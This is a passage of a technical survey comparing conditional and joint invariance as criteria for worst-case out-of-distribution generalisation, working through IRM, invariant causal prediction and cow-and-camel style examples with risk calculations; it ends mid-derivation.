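# Joint-distribution invariance and conditional invariance as criteria for worst-case out-of-distribution generalisation

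## Environments, representations and the kinds of invariance

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a statistical model's ability to predict well on data whose distribution differs from that of its training data. In domain generalisation, a much-studied form of the problem, the training data come from several known sources, such as hospitals or countries, and the model must then work in sources that contributed no data. A common approach is to look for a statistical relation that holds in all the training sources, in the hope that it also holds in new ones. Researchers differ over which relation to look for. Conditional invariance requires only that the outcome depend on the model's features in the same way in every source. Joint invariance is stricter because it requires the features and the outcome to have the same joint distribution in every source, which would also keep the model's average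 loss constant.

### Cows, camels and the worst case

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about a neural network trained to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape. A network that does this fails on a photograph of a cow on a sandy beach.

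Real systems fail in much this way. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran cow photographs through a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and no animal. They also tested a classifier under controlled conditions, using pictures from camera traps (fixed cameras that fire when something warm or moving passes). After training on pictures from ten locations, it misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine others. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error still more than doubled in the new locations, which suggests that the background was not the only cause. The overall mix of species was similar in the old and new locations, so it probably does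 not explain the gap either.

An environment, or domain, is one source or setting of data. Formally, it is a probability distribution P_e(X, Y) over inputs X and outcomes Y, where e identifies the environment. In the running example, X is a photograph, Y is "cow" or "camel", and the environments could be countries. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) contrasts Ireland, where most cow pictures show grass, with India, where many more show a city street.

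A representation is a function of the input, Z = φ(X), such as the colour of the landscape, the shape of the body, or a few hundred numbers computed inside a neural network. A classifier w turns Z into a prediction, so the whole predictor is f(X) = w(φ(X)). The choice of φ matters largely because w cannot use information that φ discards. For example, if φ keeps only the body shape, w cannot use the grass.

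The risk of a predictor in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E_e[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. The worst-case risk is the largest of these over the set 𝓔 of all environments in which the predictor may have to work:

R_worst(f) = max over e in 𝓔 of R_e(f)

Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two training environments in which 80% and 90% of the cows stand in pasture. Suppose that camels stand on sand equally often, that half of all pictures show cows, and that each mistake has a loss of 1. The rule "green means cow" then has a risk of 0.2 in one environment and 0.1 in the other. Suppose also that a rule based on body shape errs on a quarter of the pictures in every environment. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the pooled data, so it prefers the grass rule, which has an average loss of 0.15 against 0.25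 for the shape rule. (A learner with access to both cues would combine them, but if their errors were independent it would follow the landscape whenever the cues disagreed.) In a country where only one cow in ten stands on grass and only one camel in ten on sand, the grass rule has a risk of 0.9, while the shape rule's risk is still 0.25.

The training environments are thus only a sample, usually a small one, of the environments that matter. Rates of 80% and 90% are evidence that the link between cows and grass varies, but not of how far it can vary. If both rates had been 80%, the data would have contained no sign that the link was unstable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this limit for shortcuts in general. It also states that, at the other extreme, no method can succeed if 𝓔 is so broad that it includes environments with arbitrary labels.

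𝓔 is the modeller's assumption, and authors choose it very differently. Arjovsky and colleagues include every possible experimental condition, even hypothetical ones such as a world with the Sun switched off. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) also treats the training domains as a few members of a larger population, but aims instead for one predictor that is optimal in every domain. Where such a predictor exists, it also minimises the worst-case risk.

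### Four distributions that can stay the same

The joint distribution of outcome and representation factorises in two ways:

P(Y, Z) = P(Y | Z) P(Z) = P(Z | Y) P(Y)

Each side describes how one could generate a labelled picture. On the left, draw the features and then the animal given those features. On the right, draw the animal and then its features. Four criteria come straight out of the equation:

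- Conditional invariance: P(Y | Z) is the same in every environment. Among pictures with the same features, the share of cows never changes.
- Marginal invariance: P(Z) is the same in every environment. Each kind of feature turns up equally often everywhere, whatever the animal.
- Class-conditional invariance: P(Z | Y) is the same in every environment. Cows have the same spread of features everywhere, and so do camels.
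- Joint invariance: P(Y, Z), the whole product, is the same in every environment.

Risk invariance differs from invariance of a distribution because it is a property of a predictor. It holds when the predictor's risk is the same in every environment.

The names vary between papers, and "conditional invariant" is easy to misread. It refers to a fixed P(Z | Y) in both *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2018) and *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022). For a fixed P(Y | Z), Wang and Veitch use "sufficiency invariance", and *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (Nguyen, Gal and colleagues, 2021) uses "conditional distribution alignment".

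Joint invariance is equivalent to conditional and marginal invariance together. If P(Y | Z) and P(Z) are both the same in two environments, so is their product, P(Y, Z). Conversely, summing a fixed P(Y, Z) over Y gives a fixed P(Z), and dividing P(Y, Z) by P(Z) gives a fixed P(Y | Z) wherever P(Z) is not zero. Nguyen and colleagues also sum P(Y, Z) over Z, which gives a fixed P(Y). A jointly invariant representation can therefore exist only if each class has the same frequency in every environment.

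By the same reasoning, applied to the right-hand factorisation, joint invariance is equivalent to class-conditional invariance plus a fixed P(Y). Li and colleagues use this equivalence by training for a fixed P(Z | Y), which gives joint invariance if the class frequencies do not change. Marginal invariance then also follows, but they stress that the converse fails.

The landscape cue is an example of that failure. With the numbers above, half of the pictures in every environment are green and half show cows, so P(Z) and P(Y) don't change. Yet the probability that a green picture shows a cow is 0.8, 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the country. Nguyen and colleagues give a geometric example. The inputs are spread evenly on a circle of radius 2 in one domain and radius 3 in the other, and the representation divides each point by its length. Both domains then fill the unit circle evenly, so marginal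 invariance holds exactly. But each class lies on a different arc in each domain, and in the extreme case they drew, a classifier trained on one domain gets every point in the other wrong.

Conditional invariance with a fixed P(Y) is not enough for joint invariance either. Suppose Z sorts pictures into "clearly a cow", "clearly a camel" and "too foggy to tell", and half of the foggy pictures in every country show cows. In one country 10% of the pictures are foggy and in another 60% are, but both countries have equal numbers of cow and camel pictures. P(Y | Z) and P(Y) are then the same in both countries, but P(Z) differs. Much of the dispute over which criterion to use concerns cases like this one, where the relation between features and labels is stable but the proportion of hard pictures changes.

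### Fixing only the mean

A weaker form of conditional invariance fixes only the mean of Y given Z:

E_e[Y | φ(X) = z] = E_e′[Y | φ(X) = z]

for any two environments e and e′ and every value z that occurs in both. Arjovsky and colleagues arrive at it from a condition on classifiers: some single w, applied to Z, should be optimal in every environment at once. (Their training method, invariant risk minimisation or IRM, tries to enforce this.) Under squared loss the best prediction from Z is the mean of Y given Z, so one classifier can be best everywhere only if those means agree. Kamath and colleagues prove the equivalence for squared loss and for the logistic loss with two classes.

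Requiring only the mean of Y given Z to be the same across environments, rather than its full distribution, changes nothing for cows and camels. If a cow is coded as 1 and a camel as 0, the mean is the probability of a cow, which determines the full distribution. The two conditions can differ when Y is a quantity. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, Y equals an input X₁ plus zero-mean random noise, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The mean of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both environments but the variance differs, so the weaker condition holds and full conditional invariance fails.

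Both versions compare environments only at values of Z that they share, which leaves a loophole. If every photograph carried its country's watermark and φ kept the watermark, no value of Z would occur in two countries, so the condition would hold trivially, whatever else φ kept.

The table lists the implications. In the last row, if cows and camels differ in their distribution of Z, then P(Z) is a mixture of two different distributions, and only one mixing proportion can produce it. So if P(Z) is fixed, P(Y) must be too.

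| Same in every environment | Implies | Does not imply |
|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution of Y and Z | All the other criteria, and a fixed distribution of Y | – |
| Y given Z (conditional) | Fixed mean of Y given Z | Marginal, class-conditional or joint invariance |
| Mean of Y given Z | Conditional invariance, if Y has only two values | Conditional invariance otherwise |
| Z (marginal) | None of the others | Conditional, class-conditional or joint invariance |
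| Z given Y (class-conditional) | None of the others | Conditional, marginal or joint invariance |
| Conditional and marginal | Joint invariance | – |
| Class-conditional and distribution of Y | Joint invariance | – |
| Conditional and distribution of Y | Fixed mean of Y given Z | Marginal or joint invariance |
| Marginal and distribution of Y | None of the others | Conditional or joint invariance |
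| Class-conditional and marginal | Joint invariance, for two classes that differ in Z | Joint invariance in general |

### Covariate shift and label shift

Two standard kinds of change between environments each alter one factor of the joint distribution P(X, Y) and leave the other fixed. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. Under label shift, also called prior shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. Both definitions also apply to a representation Z in place of X. Covariate shift in Z is then conditional invariance without marginal invariance, and label shift in Z is class-conditional invariance with a changing P(Y).

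Changing one factor on one side of the equation generally changes both factors on the other side. Suppose the shape cue is right for 75% of cows and 75% of camels, and the share of pictures showing cows rises from 50% to 90% in a new country. Under this label shift, the share of cow-shaped pictures rises from 50% to 70%, and the probability that a cow-shaped picture shows a cow rises from 0.75 to about 0.96. Under covariate shift, the probability that a picture shows a cow stays at 0.75 for cow-shaped pictures and 0.25 for camel-shaped ones. If the share of cow-shaped pictures then rises from 50% to 70%, the share of pictures showing cows rises from 50% to 60%, and the share of cows that look like cows rises from 75% to 87.5%.

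Whether covariate shift or label shift fits a problem often depends on the direction of causation. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) links covariate shift to predicting effects from causes and label shift to predicting causes from effects. Diseases cause symptoms and objects cause images, so label shift tends to fit diagnosis and image classification. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), the typical case is two hospitals with different disease rates, where each disease causes the same symptoms at both.

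A problem can satisfy both assumptions, but only in degenerate cases. If every value of X can occur with every class, P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) together determine the joint distribution, so it cannot shift while both stay fixed. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the exception of a label that the input determines completely. For example, a good photograph leaves no doubt whether the animal is a cow, so P(Y | X) is 0 or 1 in every country, even if the proportion of cows differs.

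The choice of φ matters here too, but differently for the two shifts. If P(X | Y) is the same everywhere, then so is P(φ(X) | Y) for any φ, because the same function is applied to the same distribution. But P(Y | φ(X)) can vary even when P(Y | X) is fixed. The whole photograph determines the animal in every country, but if φ keeps only the colour of the landscape, the probability of a cow given green is 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in another. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines whether covariate shift still holds when the features carry less information.

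Cows stand on grass more often in some countries than in others, so P(X | Y) for the whole photograph is not fixed, and the plain label shift assumption also fails. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a weaker assumption, generalised label shift, under which P(φ(X) | Y) is fixed for some representation φ even though P(X | Y) is not. Body shape would be such a representation if cows had the same build everywhere.

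Several factors can change at once between environments. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* that class frequencies and the appearance of each class commonly shift together, as when a new habitat has different numbers of each species and the animals are also photographed differently. P(Y | X) can also change, which researchers call concept shift. For example, a revised treatment protocol can lead to different outcomes for patients with the same records.

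## The case for conditional invariance

If P(Y | X) can change between environments, a modeller needs a reason to expect that P(Y | Z) will stay the same for a particular Z. The usual reason is causal. An outcome should depend on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, even if those causes are more common in some places than in others. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of an insurer who predicts claims from a car's colour and its number of safety features. Both are correlated with claims, but only the safety features prevent accidents. Once drivers find out how the insurer sets premiums, some fit more safety features, and their claims fall as predicted. Others choose a different colour, which lowers their premium but not their chance of making a claim. The link between safety features and claims therefore stays the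 same after drivers respond, but the link between colour and claims does not.

### Invariant causal prediction

Structural equation models make the causal argument precise by writing each variable as a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these functions, for example by setting a variable to a constant. As long as nobody intervenes on Y itself, Y responds to its parents in the same way, so P(Y | parents of Y) is the same in every environment, however much the distribution of the parents changes. The distribution of Y given a different set of inputs can change, such as when the set leaves out a parent or includes an effect of Y that someone has intervened on.

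Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, trace this principle back to work by Haavelmo in 1944 and use it in reverse. Instead of starting from known causes and deducing an invariance, they look for invariances in the data and infer the causes. The linear version of their method, invariant causal prediction, assumes that in every environment

Y = μ + Xγ* + ε

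where S* is the set of inputs with non-zero coefficients in γ*, and X_S* stands for those inputs. The noise ε must have the same distribution everywhere and be independent of X_S*, but X can have any distribution. The parents of Y satisfy this assumption if the environments differ only by interventions on other variables.

For every subset S of the inputs, the method tests whether a regression of Y on X_S has the same coefficients and spread of errors in all environments. It discards the subsets that fail and returns the inputs common to all the remaining subsets. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α the result contains no input from outside S*. This holds because S* passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, the inputs common to all the passing subsets must lie inside it.

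In yeast data that Peters and colleagues analysed, for instance, the activity of one gene varied more in experiments where researchers had deleted some other gene than in normal yeast. The empty set of inputs therefore fails the test. Given the activity of a second gene, however, the distribution of the first did not differ significantly between the two settings, so the set containing only the second gene passes. The method then returns the second gene, unless a set without it also passes, in which case it returns nothing.

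The guarantee is only against including variables that are not causes, so the method can still miss causes or return no variables. With a single environment it should return none, because the empty set is trivially invariant. Each additional environment can only rule out more subsets, which can reveal more of the causes.

### From finding causes to predicting

This caution is a drawback when the aim is prediction. If all the training environments are identical, every subset of the inputs passes the invariance test, and the method predicts Y from no inputs. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) instead choose the subset that has the smallest prediction error on held-out training data among those that pass the test. When the environments are identical, this is the full set of inputs. The chosen subset may include variables that are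 not causes of Y, as long as the training data show no change in their relation to Y.

The central assumption of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues is that some subset S of the inputs has the same P(Y | X_S) in every training environment and in the test environment. This is weaker than covariate shift, which requires a fixed P(Y | X) for all the inputs. The training data can be used to test whether P(Y | X_S) is the same across the training environments, but not whether it stays the same in the test environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues accept this because they believe that nothing useful can be said about an unseen environment without such an assumption.

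Given the assumption, they prove that the subset yields the best possible worst case. Let 𝒫_S be the set of all distributions of (X, Y) that share the same P(Y | X_S), and let f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S] be the mean of Y given the inputs in S. (The distributions must also have densities with respect to a common product measure.) Then, under squared loss, no continuous predictor f has a smaller worst-case risk over 𝒫_S than f_S:

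sup over P in 𝒫_S of E_P[(Y − f_S(X))²] ≤ sup over P in 𝒫_S of E_P[(Y − f(X))²]

The proof shows that for any rival f, and any environment Q in which f_S does badly, there is another environment in which f does at least as badly. Write X_N for the inputs outside S. Starting from Q, build a new distribution P that keeps Q's distribution of (X_S, Y) and Q's distribution of X_N, but makes the two independent:

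p(x, y) = q(x_S, y) · q(x_N)

P has the same P(Y | X_S), so it belongs to 𝒫_S, but under P, X_N is independent of (X_S, Y). For any fixed value of x_N, the rival f is a function of x_S alone, so its mean squared error is at least that of the conditional mean f_S. Averaging over x_N preserves the inequality, so the risk of f under P is at least the risk of f_S under P. The latter equals the risk of f_S under Q, because f_S depends only on X_S and (X_S, Y) has the same distribution under P and Q. Since Q was arbitrary, the worst-case risk of f is at least that of f_S.

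In the cows and camels example, the proof uses a hypothetical country where the landscape is unrelated to the animal. Landscape does not help a classifier identify the animal there, so only body shape is useful.

The theorem's proof requires 𝒫_S to contain a country where the landscape is uninformative. If the landscape is informative in every environment, the proof fails, and a predictor that uses the landscape may have the lower worst-case risk. Kühne and colleagues show that this problem is real. In their setting, the causal graph and the permitted interventions determine the set of environments. Their proof that one particular invariant set (the "stable blanket") is worst-case optimal requires some interventions to be strong enough to make the unstable inputs uninformative.

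Secondly, the family 𝒫_S changes with S. Suppose half the pictures in every country show cows. The empty set is then invariant, because P(Y) is fixed, so the theorem applies both to the predictor based on body shape and to one that ignores the photograph and always gives cows a probability of one half. Each has the lowest worst-case risk over its own family, but the families differ. The family for body shape includes countries with few cows, and the family for the empty set includes countries where body shape is misleading. So the theorem does not rank two invariant sets, as Kühne and colleagues point out, and a modeller who finds several needs another way to choose between them.

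Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare average as well as worst-case losses. In one linear model, Y has some causes and one effect, and the strength of the effect varies randomly between environments around a mean of zero. In every environment, the expected loss of the predictor based on the causes is the variance of the noise in Y. The regression on the pooled data, which also uses the effect, has an expected loss at least as large when averaged over new environments. If the strength of the effect varies around some other mean, the causal predictor is sure to have the lower loss only when the variation is large enough.

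Their experiments support this. They used the yeast data to predict the activity of one gene from ten others, and tested each prediction on an experiment that deleted one of those ten. In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and ordinary pooled regression did well. In 269 others the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause, and using the invariant subset gave fewer severe errors than pooling. It was the only automatic method in the comparison to give reasonable predictions in both groups. On a dataset about schools it did no better than pooling, probably because the schools did not differ much. These results support the narrower claim that invariance helps when environments differ strongly and does little harm otherwise.

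### What conditional invariance fixes and what it leaves free

The minimax theorem compares predictors, but it does not say how large the risk of f_S will be in a new environment. To find out, split the risk according to the value of the representation. For a classifier w on Z, let

r(z) = E[ℓ(w(z), Y) | Z = z]

be the expected loss on examples with Z = z. Under conditional invariance r(z) is the same in every environment, because it depends only on w and on P(Y | Z = z). The risk in environment e is the average of r over the values of Z that occur there:

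R_e(f) = E_e[r(Z)] = ∫ r(z) dP_e(z)

Only the weights P_e(z) can change. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so R_e(f) is at most the largest r(z) in every environment, however far P(Z) shifts.

In the example of the foggy photographs, suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on the clear pictures and misclassifies half of the foggy ones, so r(z) is 0 for the clear pictures and 0.5 for the foggy ones. Its error rate is 5% in the country where 10% of the pictures are foggy and 30% in the country where 60% are. The error rate cannot exceed 50%, which it reaches only if every picture is foggy.

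The error rate has risen sixfold, but supporters of conditional invariance can reply that nothing is wrong with the classifier. For each z, the best w chooses the prediction with the smallest r(z). Changing how often each z occurs does not change that choice, so the same w is optimal in both countries, and retraining on labelled data from the foggy country with the same Z would not help. The extra errors come from pictures that are harder to classify. By contrast, if a classifier relies on the landscape, its rule becomes wrong when the link between cows and grass weakens, so it makes more errors and retraining would help.

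The bound can still be weak. If the largest r(z) is 0.5, the bound is no better than guessing. Under squared loss, r(z) is the variance of Y given Z = z, which may have no upper limit. For example, if Y becomes noisier as one of its causes grows, the risk can increase indefinitely as the environment shifts towards larger values of that cause.

The risk is constant in one special case, where Y = g(parents of Y) + ε and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the parents. The conditional mean is then g, the prediction error is exactly ε, and the risk under squared loss is the variance of ε in every environment. r(z) is therefore constant, so its average does not depend on the weights. Kühne and colleagues state this result and note that without additive noise the risk can vary, but only through the distribution of the parents. In their simulations, they used a neural network to intervene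 on the inputs, either to harm the predictor or to lower its predictions. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the predictor based on the parents had the same error at every intervention strength. A predictor that used all the inputs did better under weak interventions and much worse under strong ones.

Additive noise therefore gives risk invariance without joint invariance. The loss remains the same even if the distribution of the causes changes completely and P(Y, Z) changes as a result.

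### Invariant risk minimisation

Choosing a subset of the inputs makes sense when the inputs are genes or blood tests. It makes little sense for photographs, since no pixel is a cause of the label "cow". The search over subsets also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the subset by a learned representation φ, which could extract something like body shape from the pixels. They look for the pair of φ and w that solves

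minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ) over the training environments,

subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier on φ(X) has a lower risk in e than w.

The sum rewards accurate prediction, and the constraint is the single-classifier condition, which under squared loss is equivalent to a fixed mean of Y given φ(X). (In practice they train an approximation, IRMv1, which does not always find the same predictor.)

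Requiring only the mean to stay fixed deliberately relaxes the condition of Peters and colleagues. In the full version of the example with noise variances of 10 and 20, Y equals X₁ plus noise, and a further input X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁, which causes Y, has the same variance as the noise in Y, 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Since X₂ is almost a copy of Y, a regression on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and X₁ the small remainder. An intervention that sets X₂ to a million would make either regression's predictions badly wrong. The regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments, and its risk is the variance of the noise in Y. Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ because the variance of this regression's errors differs between the environments, whereas IRM accepts X₁.

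Under this relaxation, the variance of Y given Z can change between environments, so r(z) can change too, and the bound above fails. Arjovsky and colleagues restore a bound by assuming that the noise variance stays within a finite range across the environments they consider.

Suppose 𝓔 contains every environment that interventions can produce without changing the mean of Y given its parents or taking the noise variance out of range. They claim that a predictor is then invariant over 𝓔 if and only if it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and if and only if it predicts Y by its mean given its direct causes. Arjovsky (2019), in his doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, adds that this equivalence holds only if all such interventions are included. If only some of them can occur, more predictors are invariant, and the causal one is just one of them.

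### A worked example with two bits

Kamath and colleagues reduce the problem to two binary inputs, so everything can be calculated by hand. The outcome Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ is Y with its sign flipped with probability α, and X₂ is Y with its sign flipped with probability β. They had in mind handwritten digits, where X₁ is the shape and X₂ is the colour, but the numbers also fit the cows and camels. With α = 0.25, the shape does not match Y in a quarter of the pictures in every environment. The colour does not match Y in 10% and 20% of the pictures in the two training environments, written (α, β) = (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), and in 90% in the test environment, (0.25, 0.9).

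ERM pools the training data, in which the colour is wrong 15% of the time, and predicts the mean of Y given both inputs. That mean is 0.889 if the shape and colour are both +1, and −0.308 if the shape is +1 and the colour is −1. The prediction always has the same sign as the colour.

IRM cannot use the colour, because the mean of Y given X₂ = +1 is 1 − 2β, which is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other. Combining the colour with the shape does not help, because the mean of Y given that both inputs are +1 also differs, at 0.93 and 0.85. The mean of Y given X₁ = +1 is 0.5 in both environments, and IRM predicts 0.5 or −0.5 according to the shape. The only other predictor that is invariant for every β is the constant 0, which IRM does not choose because its loss is higher.

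The table gives each predictor's expected square loss, with the factor of ½ that Kamath and colleagues use. The test-environment figures are theirs, and the training losses for ERM follow from the predictions above.

| Predictor | Colour wrong 10% (training) | Colour wrong 20% (training) | Colour wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (colour and shape) | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| IRM (shape only) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
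| Constant 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ERM has a clearly lower loss than IRM in training but a much higher one in the test, where it gets the sign wrong 90% of the time and does worse than a predictor that ignores the inputs. ERM's loss rises linearly with β and overtakes IRM's when the colour is wrong about 30% of the time. The case for the invariant predictor therefore depends on which environments 𝓔 contains. If the colour were never wrong more than about 30% of the time, ERM would have the lower risk in every environment.

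The example also doesn't distinguish conditional from joint invariance, because the shape satisfies both criteria. X₁ is +1 for half of the examples in every environment, so P(X₁) is fixed as well as P(Y | X₁). IRM's loss would stay the same even if one shape became more common, because r(z) equals 0.375 for both values of X₁.

### From the training environments to all environments

Every argument so far assumes an invariance that holds in all environments, but a learner sees only a few. In the thesis, Arjovsky says that learning such an invariance requires that one exist and that the training environments be numerous and varied enough to rule out false invariances. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that enough varied environments will rule out the false ones when the data follow a linear model.

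Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a more general result. They divide the inputs into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and take 𝓔 to be the family of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues: all distributions with one fixed P(Y | X₁). They let φ and w be any continuous functions, assume that the learner can solve IRM's minimisation problem exactly, and require the full P(Y | φ(X)) to be fixed rather than just its mean. Under squared loss, every solution then minimises the worst-case risk over 𝓔 if four conditions hold:

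- Every continuous φ that is invariant in the training environments is also invariant in all of 𝓔.
- The training environments between them cover all possible values of X₁.
- The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
- The probability density of Y given X₁ is continuous.

For classification with cross-entropy loss, a different condition replaces the last one: at least two classes must be possible at every value of X₁.

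The main step of the proof shows that a representation can be invariant over the whole of 𝓔 only if it ignores X₂. Take X₁ to be body shape and X₂ to be landscape, and suppose that for some shape φ gives different values on grass and on sand. Since 𝓔 contains every distribution with the right P(Y | X₁), it contains a country where all animals have this shape, all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand, and another where the landscapes are swapped. A picture with this shape on grass always shows a cow in the first country and a camel in the second. P(Y | φ(X)) therefore differs between them, and φ is not invariant. The construction works only if both animals are possible for the given shape, which is why the classification theorem has its extra condition.

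IRM must therefore choose among functions of X₁. The second and third conditions, together with continuity, ensure that it can learn the mean of Y given X₁. This predictor has the lowest worst-case risk, by the same independence argument that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use.

The theorem depends mainly on its first condition, which Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge does not hold in general. It fails, for example, when cows stand on grass equally often in both training countries but not elsewhere. Peters and colleagues and Arjovsky and colleagues provide the known guarantees that it holds, but only for linear models. Toyota and Fukumizu leave open which training environments would be enough to guarantee it for the broad family in their theorem.

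## The case for joint invariance

IRM can choose the wrong predictor even when every representation that is invariant in training is also invariant in every other environment. Toyota and Fukumizu rule this out by assuming that 𝓔 contains every distribution with a given P(Y | X₁), so that only functions of X₁ can be invariant. Kamath and colleagues consider a narrower 𝓔, in which two different inputs each have a fixed relation to Y. IRM then picks the input with the lower training loss, which can have the higher worst-case loss.

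### Two invariant cues

As in the two-bit example, Y is +1 or −1, but the inputs X₁ and X₂ can now also be 0. One can think of them as two cues, such as body shape and coat, that indicate a cow (+1), a camel (−1) or neither (0). The environments differ only in a number θ between −1/6 and 1/3. In every environment, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and X₁ takes each of its values with probability 1/3. X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, and +1 or −1 with probability 1/3 − θ each, so the coat indicates neither animal more often when θ is larger.

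The mean of Y given both cues is

E_θ[Y | X₁, X₂] = 0.3(X₁ + X₂) + g_θ(X₁, X₂)

Kamath and colleagues chose the term g_θ so that it averages to zero over X₂ for each value of X₁, and over X₁ for each value of X₂. Averaging the right-hand side over X₂ gives the mean of Y given X₁ alone. The g_θ term drops out, and so does the X₂ term, because X₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. This leaves E[Y | X₁] = 0.3X₁, and the same argument gives E[Y | X₂] = 0.3X₂. Neither formula contains θ, so each cue on its own satisfies IRM's condition. Since Y has only two values, its mean given either cue determines its whole distribution given that cue, so replacing IRM's condition with full conditional invariance would not change anything.

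The purpose of g_θ is to stop a learner from combining the cues. When both cues point to a cow, the mean of Y is 0.66 at θ = −0.1 but 0.31 at θ = 0.3. Kamath and colleagues prove that a predictor invariant over all of 𝓔 can use at most one of the two cues, and that almost any two or more training environments are enough to establish this. IRM can therefore choose only f₁ = 0.3X₁, f₂ = 0.3X₂ or the constant 0.

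When f is the mean of Y given some cue, its mean squared error is E[Y²] − E[f²], and Y² is always 1. With the factor of ½ that Kamath and colleagues use, the losses are

L(f₁) = ½(1 − 0.09 · E[X₁²]) = ½(1 − 0.09 · 2/3) = 0.47

L(f₂) = ½(1 − 0.09 · E[X₂²]) = ½(1 − 0.09 · (2/3 − 2θ)) = 0.47 + 0.09θ

Here E[X₂²] is the probability that X₂ is not 0. The table shows the losses in two possible training environments and two possible test environments.

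| Environment | How often X₂ is 0 | Loss of f₁ | Loss of f₂ | Loss of the constant 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = −0.10 (training) | 13% | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.500 |
| θ = −0.05 (training) | 23% | 0.470 | 0.466 | 0.500 |
| θ = 0.10 (test) | 53% | 0.470 | 0.479 | 0.500 |
| θ = 0.30 (test) | 93% | 0.470 | 0.497 | 0.500 |

IRM chooses f₂ whenever the average θ of the training environments is below 0, as it is here. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always 0 and the loss of f₂ rises towards 0.50, the loss of a predictor that ignores the inputs. The worst-case loss of f₁ is lower, at 0.47.

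In the two-bit example ERM did far worse than the constant predictor, whereas f₂ never does, because its loss r(z) is 0.455 when X₂ is +1 or −1 and 0.5 when X₂ is 0. The problem is that f₂ has a lower loss than f₁ in every training environment but a higher loss in the worst case. Kamath and colleagues would accept an invariant predictor whose loss varied because Y was noisier in some environments, as long as the same invariant predictor remained the best one everywhere.

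The problem cannot arise if one predictor is the best possible in every domain. Vuong and colleagues study this case. In their causal model, the label depends on a set of causal features whose distribution may change between domains. If training covers those features well enough, the predictor based on them is optimal in every domain, so also fixing their distribution does not help. In the example with two cues, no such predictor exists because the best way to combine the cues depends on θ.

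### Why a fixed joint distribution fixes the risk

Joint invariance distinguishes the two cues. P(X₁) and P(Y | X₁) are both fixed, so the joint distribution of Y and X₁ is also fixed. P(X₂) changes with θ, so X₂ is not jointly invariant. A learner could see this from the training environments in the table, where X₂ is 0 in 13% and 23% of the examples. Kamath and colleagues point out that a learner requiring joint invariance would have chosen f₁.

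The reason is general. Let f(X) = w(φ(X)) be any predictor based on a representation Z. Its risk in environment e is

R_e(f) = E_e[ℓ(w(Z), Y)] = ∫ ℓ(w(z), y) dP_e(z, y)

This formula depends on the environment only through P_e(z, y). If P(Y, Z) is the same in every environment, so is the integral, for any loss ℓ and classifier w for which the expected loss exists. The average training risk, the risk in any single environment and the worst-case risk are then equal, so minimising training risk over w also minimises worst-case risk. Among jointly invariant representations, the one with the lowest training risk also has the lowest worst-case risk. Conditional invariance does not guarantee the same ranking, and the two cues show how the order can reverse.

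The pair (w(Z), Y) has the same distribution in every country, so the classifier has the same average loss, misses the same share of cows and raises the same share of false alarms in each.

The result also holds for restricted classes of classifiers, such as linear ones, but the corresponding result for conditional invariance does not. Suppose the mean of Y given Z = z is z² in every environment, and the learner can fit only straight lines. In an environment where Z stays close to 1, the best line has a slope of about 2, and in one where Z stays close to 3, the best slope is about 6. No single line is best in both environments, even if P(Y | Z) is the same. If P(Z) were also the same, the same line would be best in both.

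For an outcome of +1 or −1 under squared loss, the implication also runs the other way: if every predictor on Z has a constant risk, then Z is jointly invariant. To see this, take any set A of feature values, and let the predictor answer t when Z is in A and 0 otherwise. Writing 1_A for the variable that is 1 when Z is in A and 0 otherwise, its mean squared error is

1 − 2t · E_e[Y · 1_A] + t² · P_e(Z in A)

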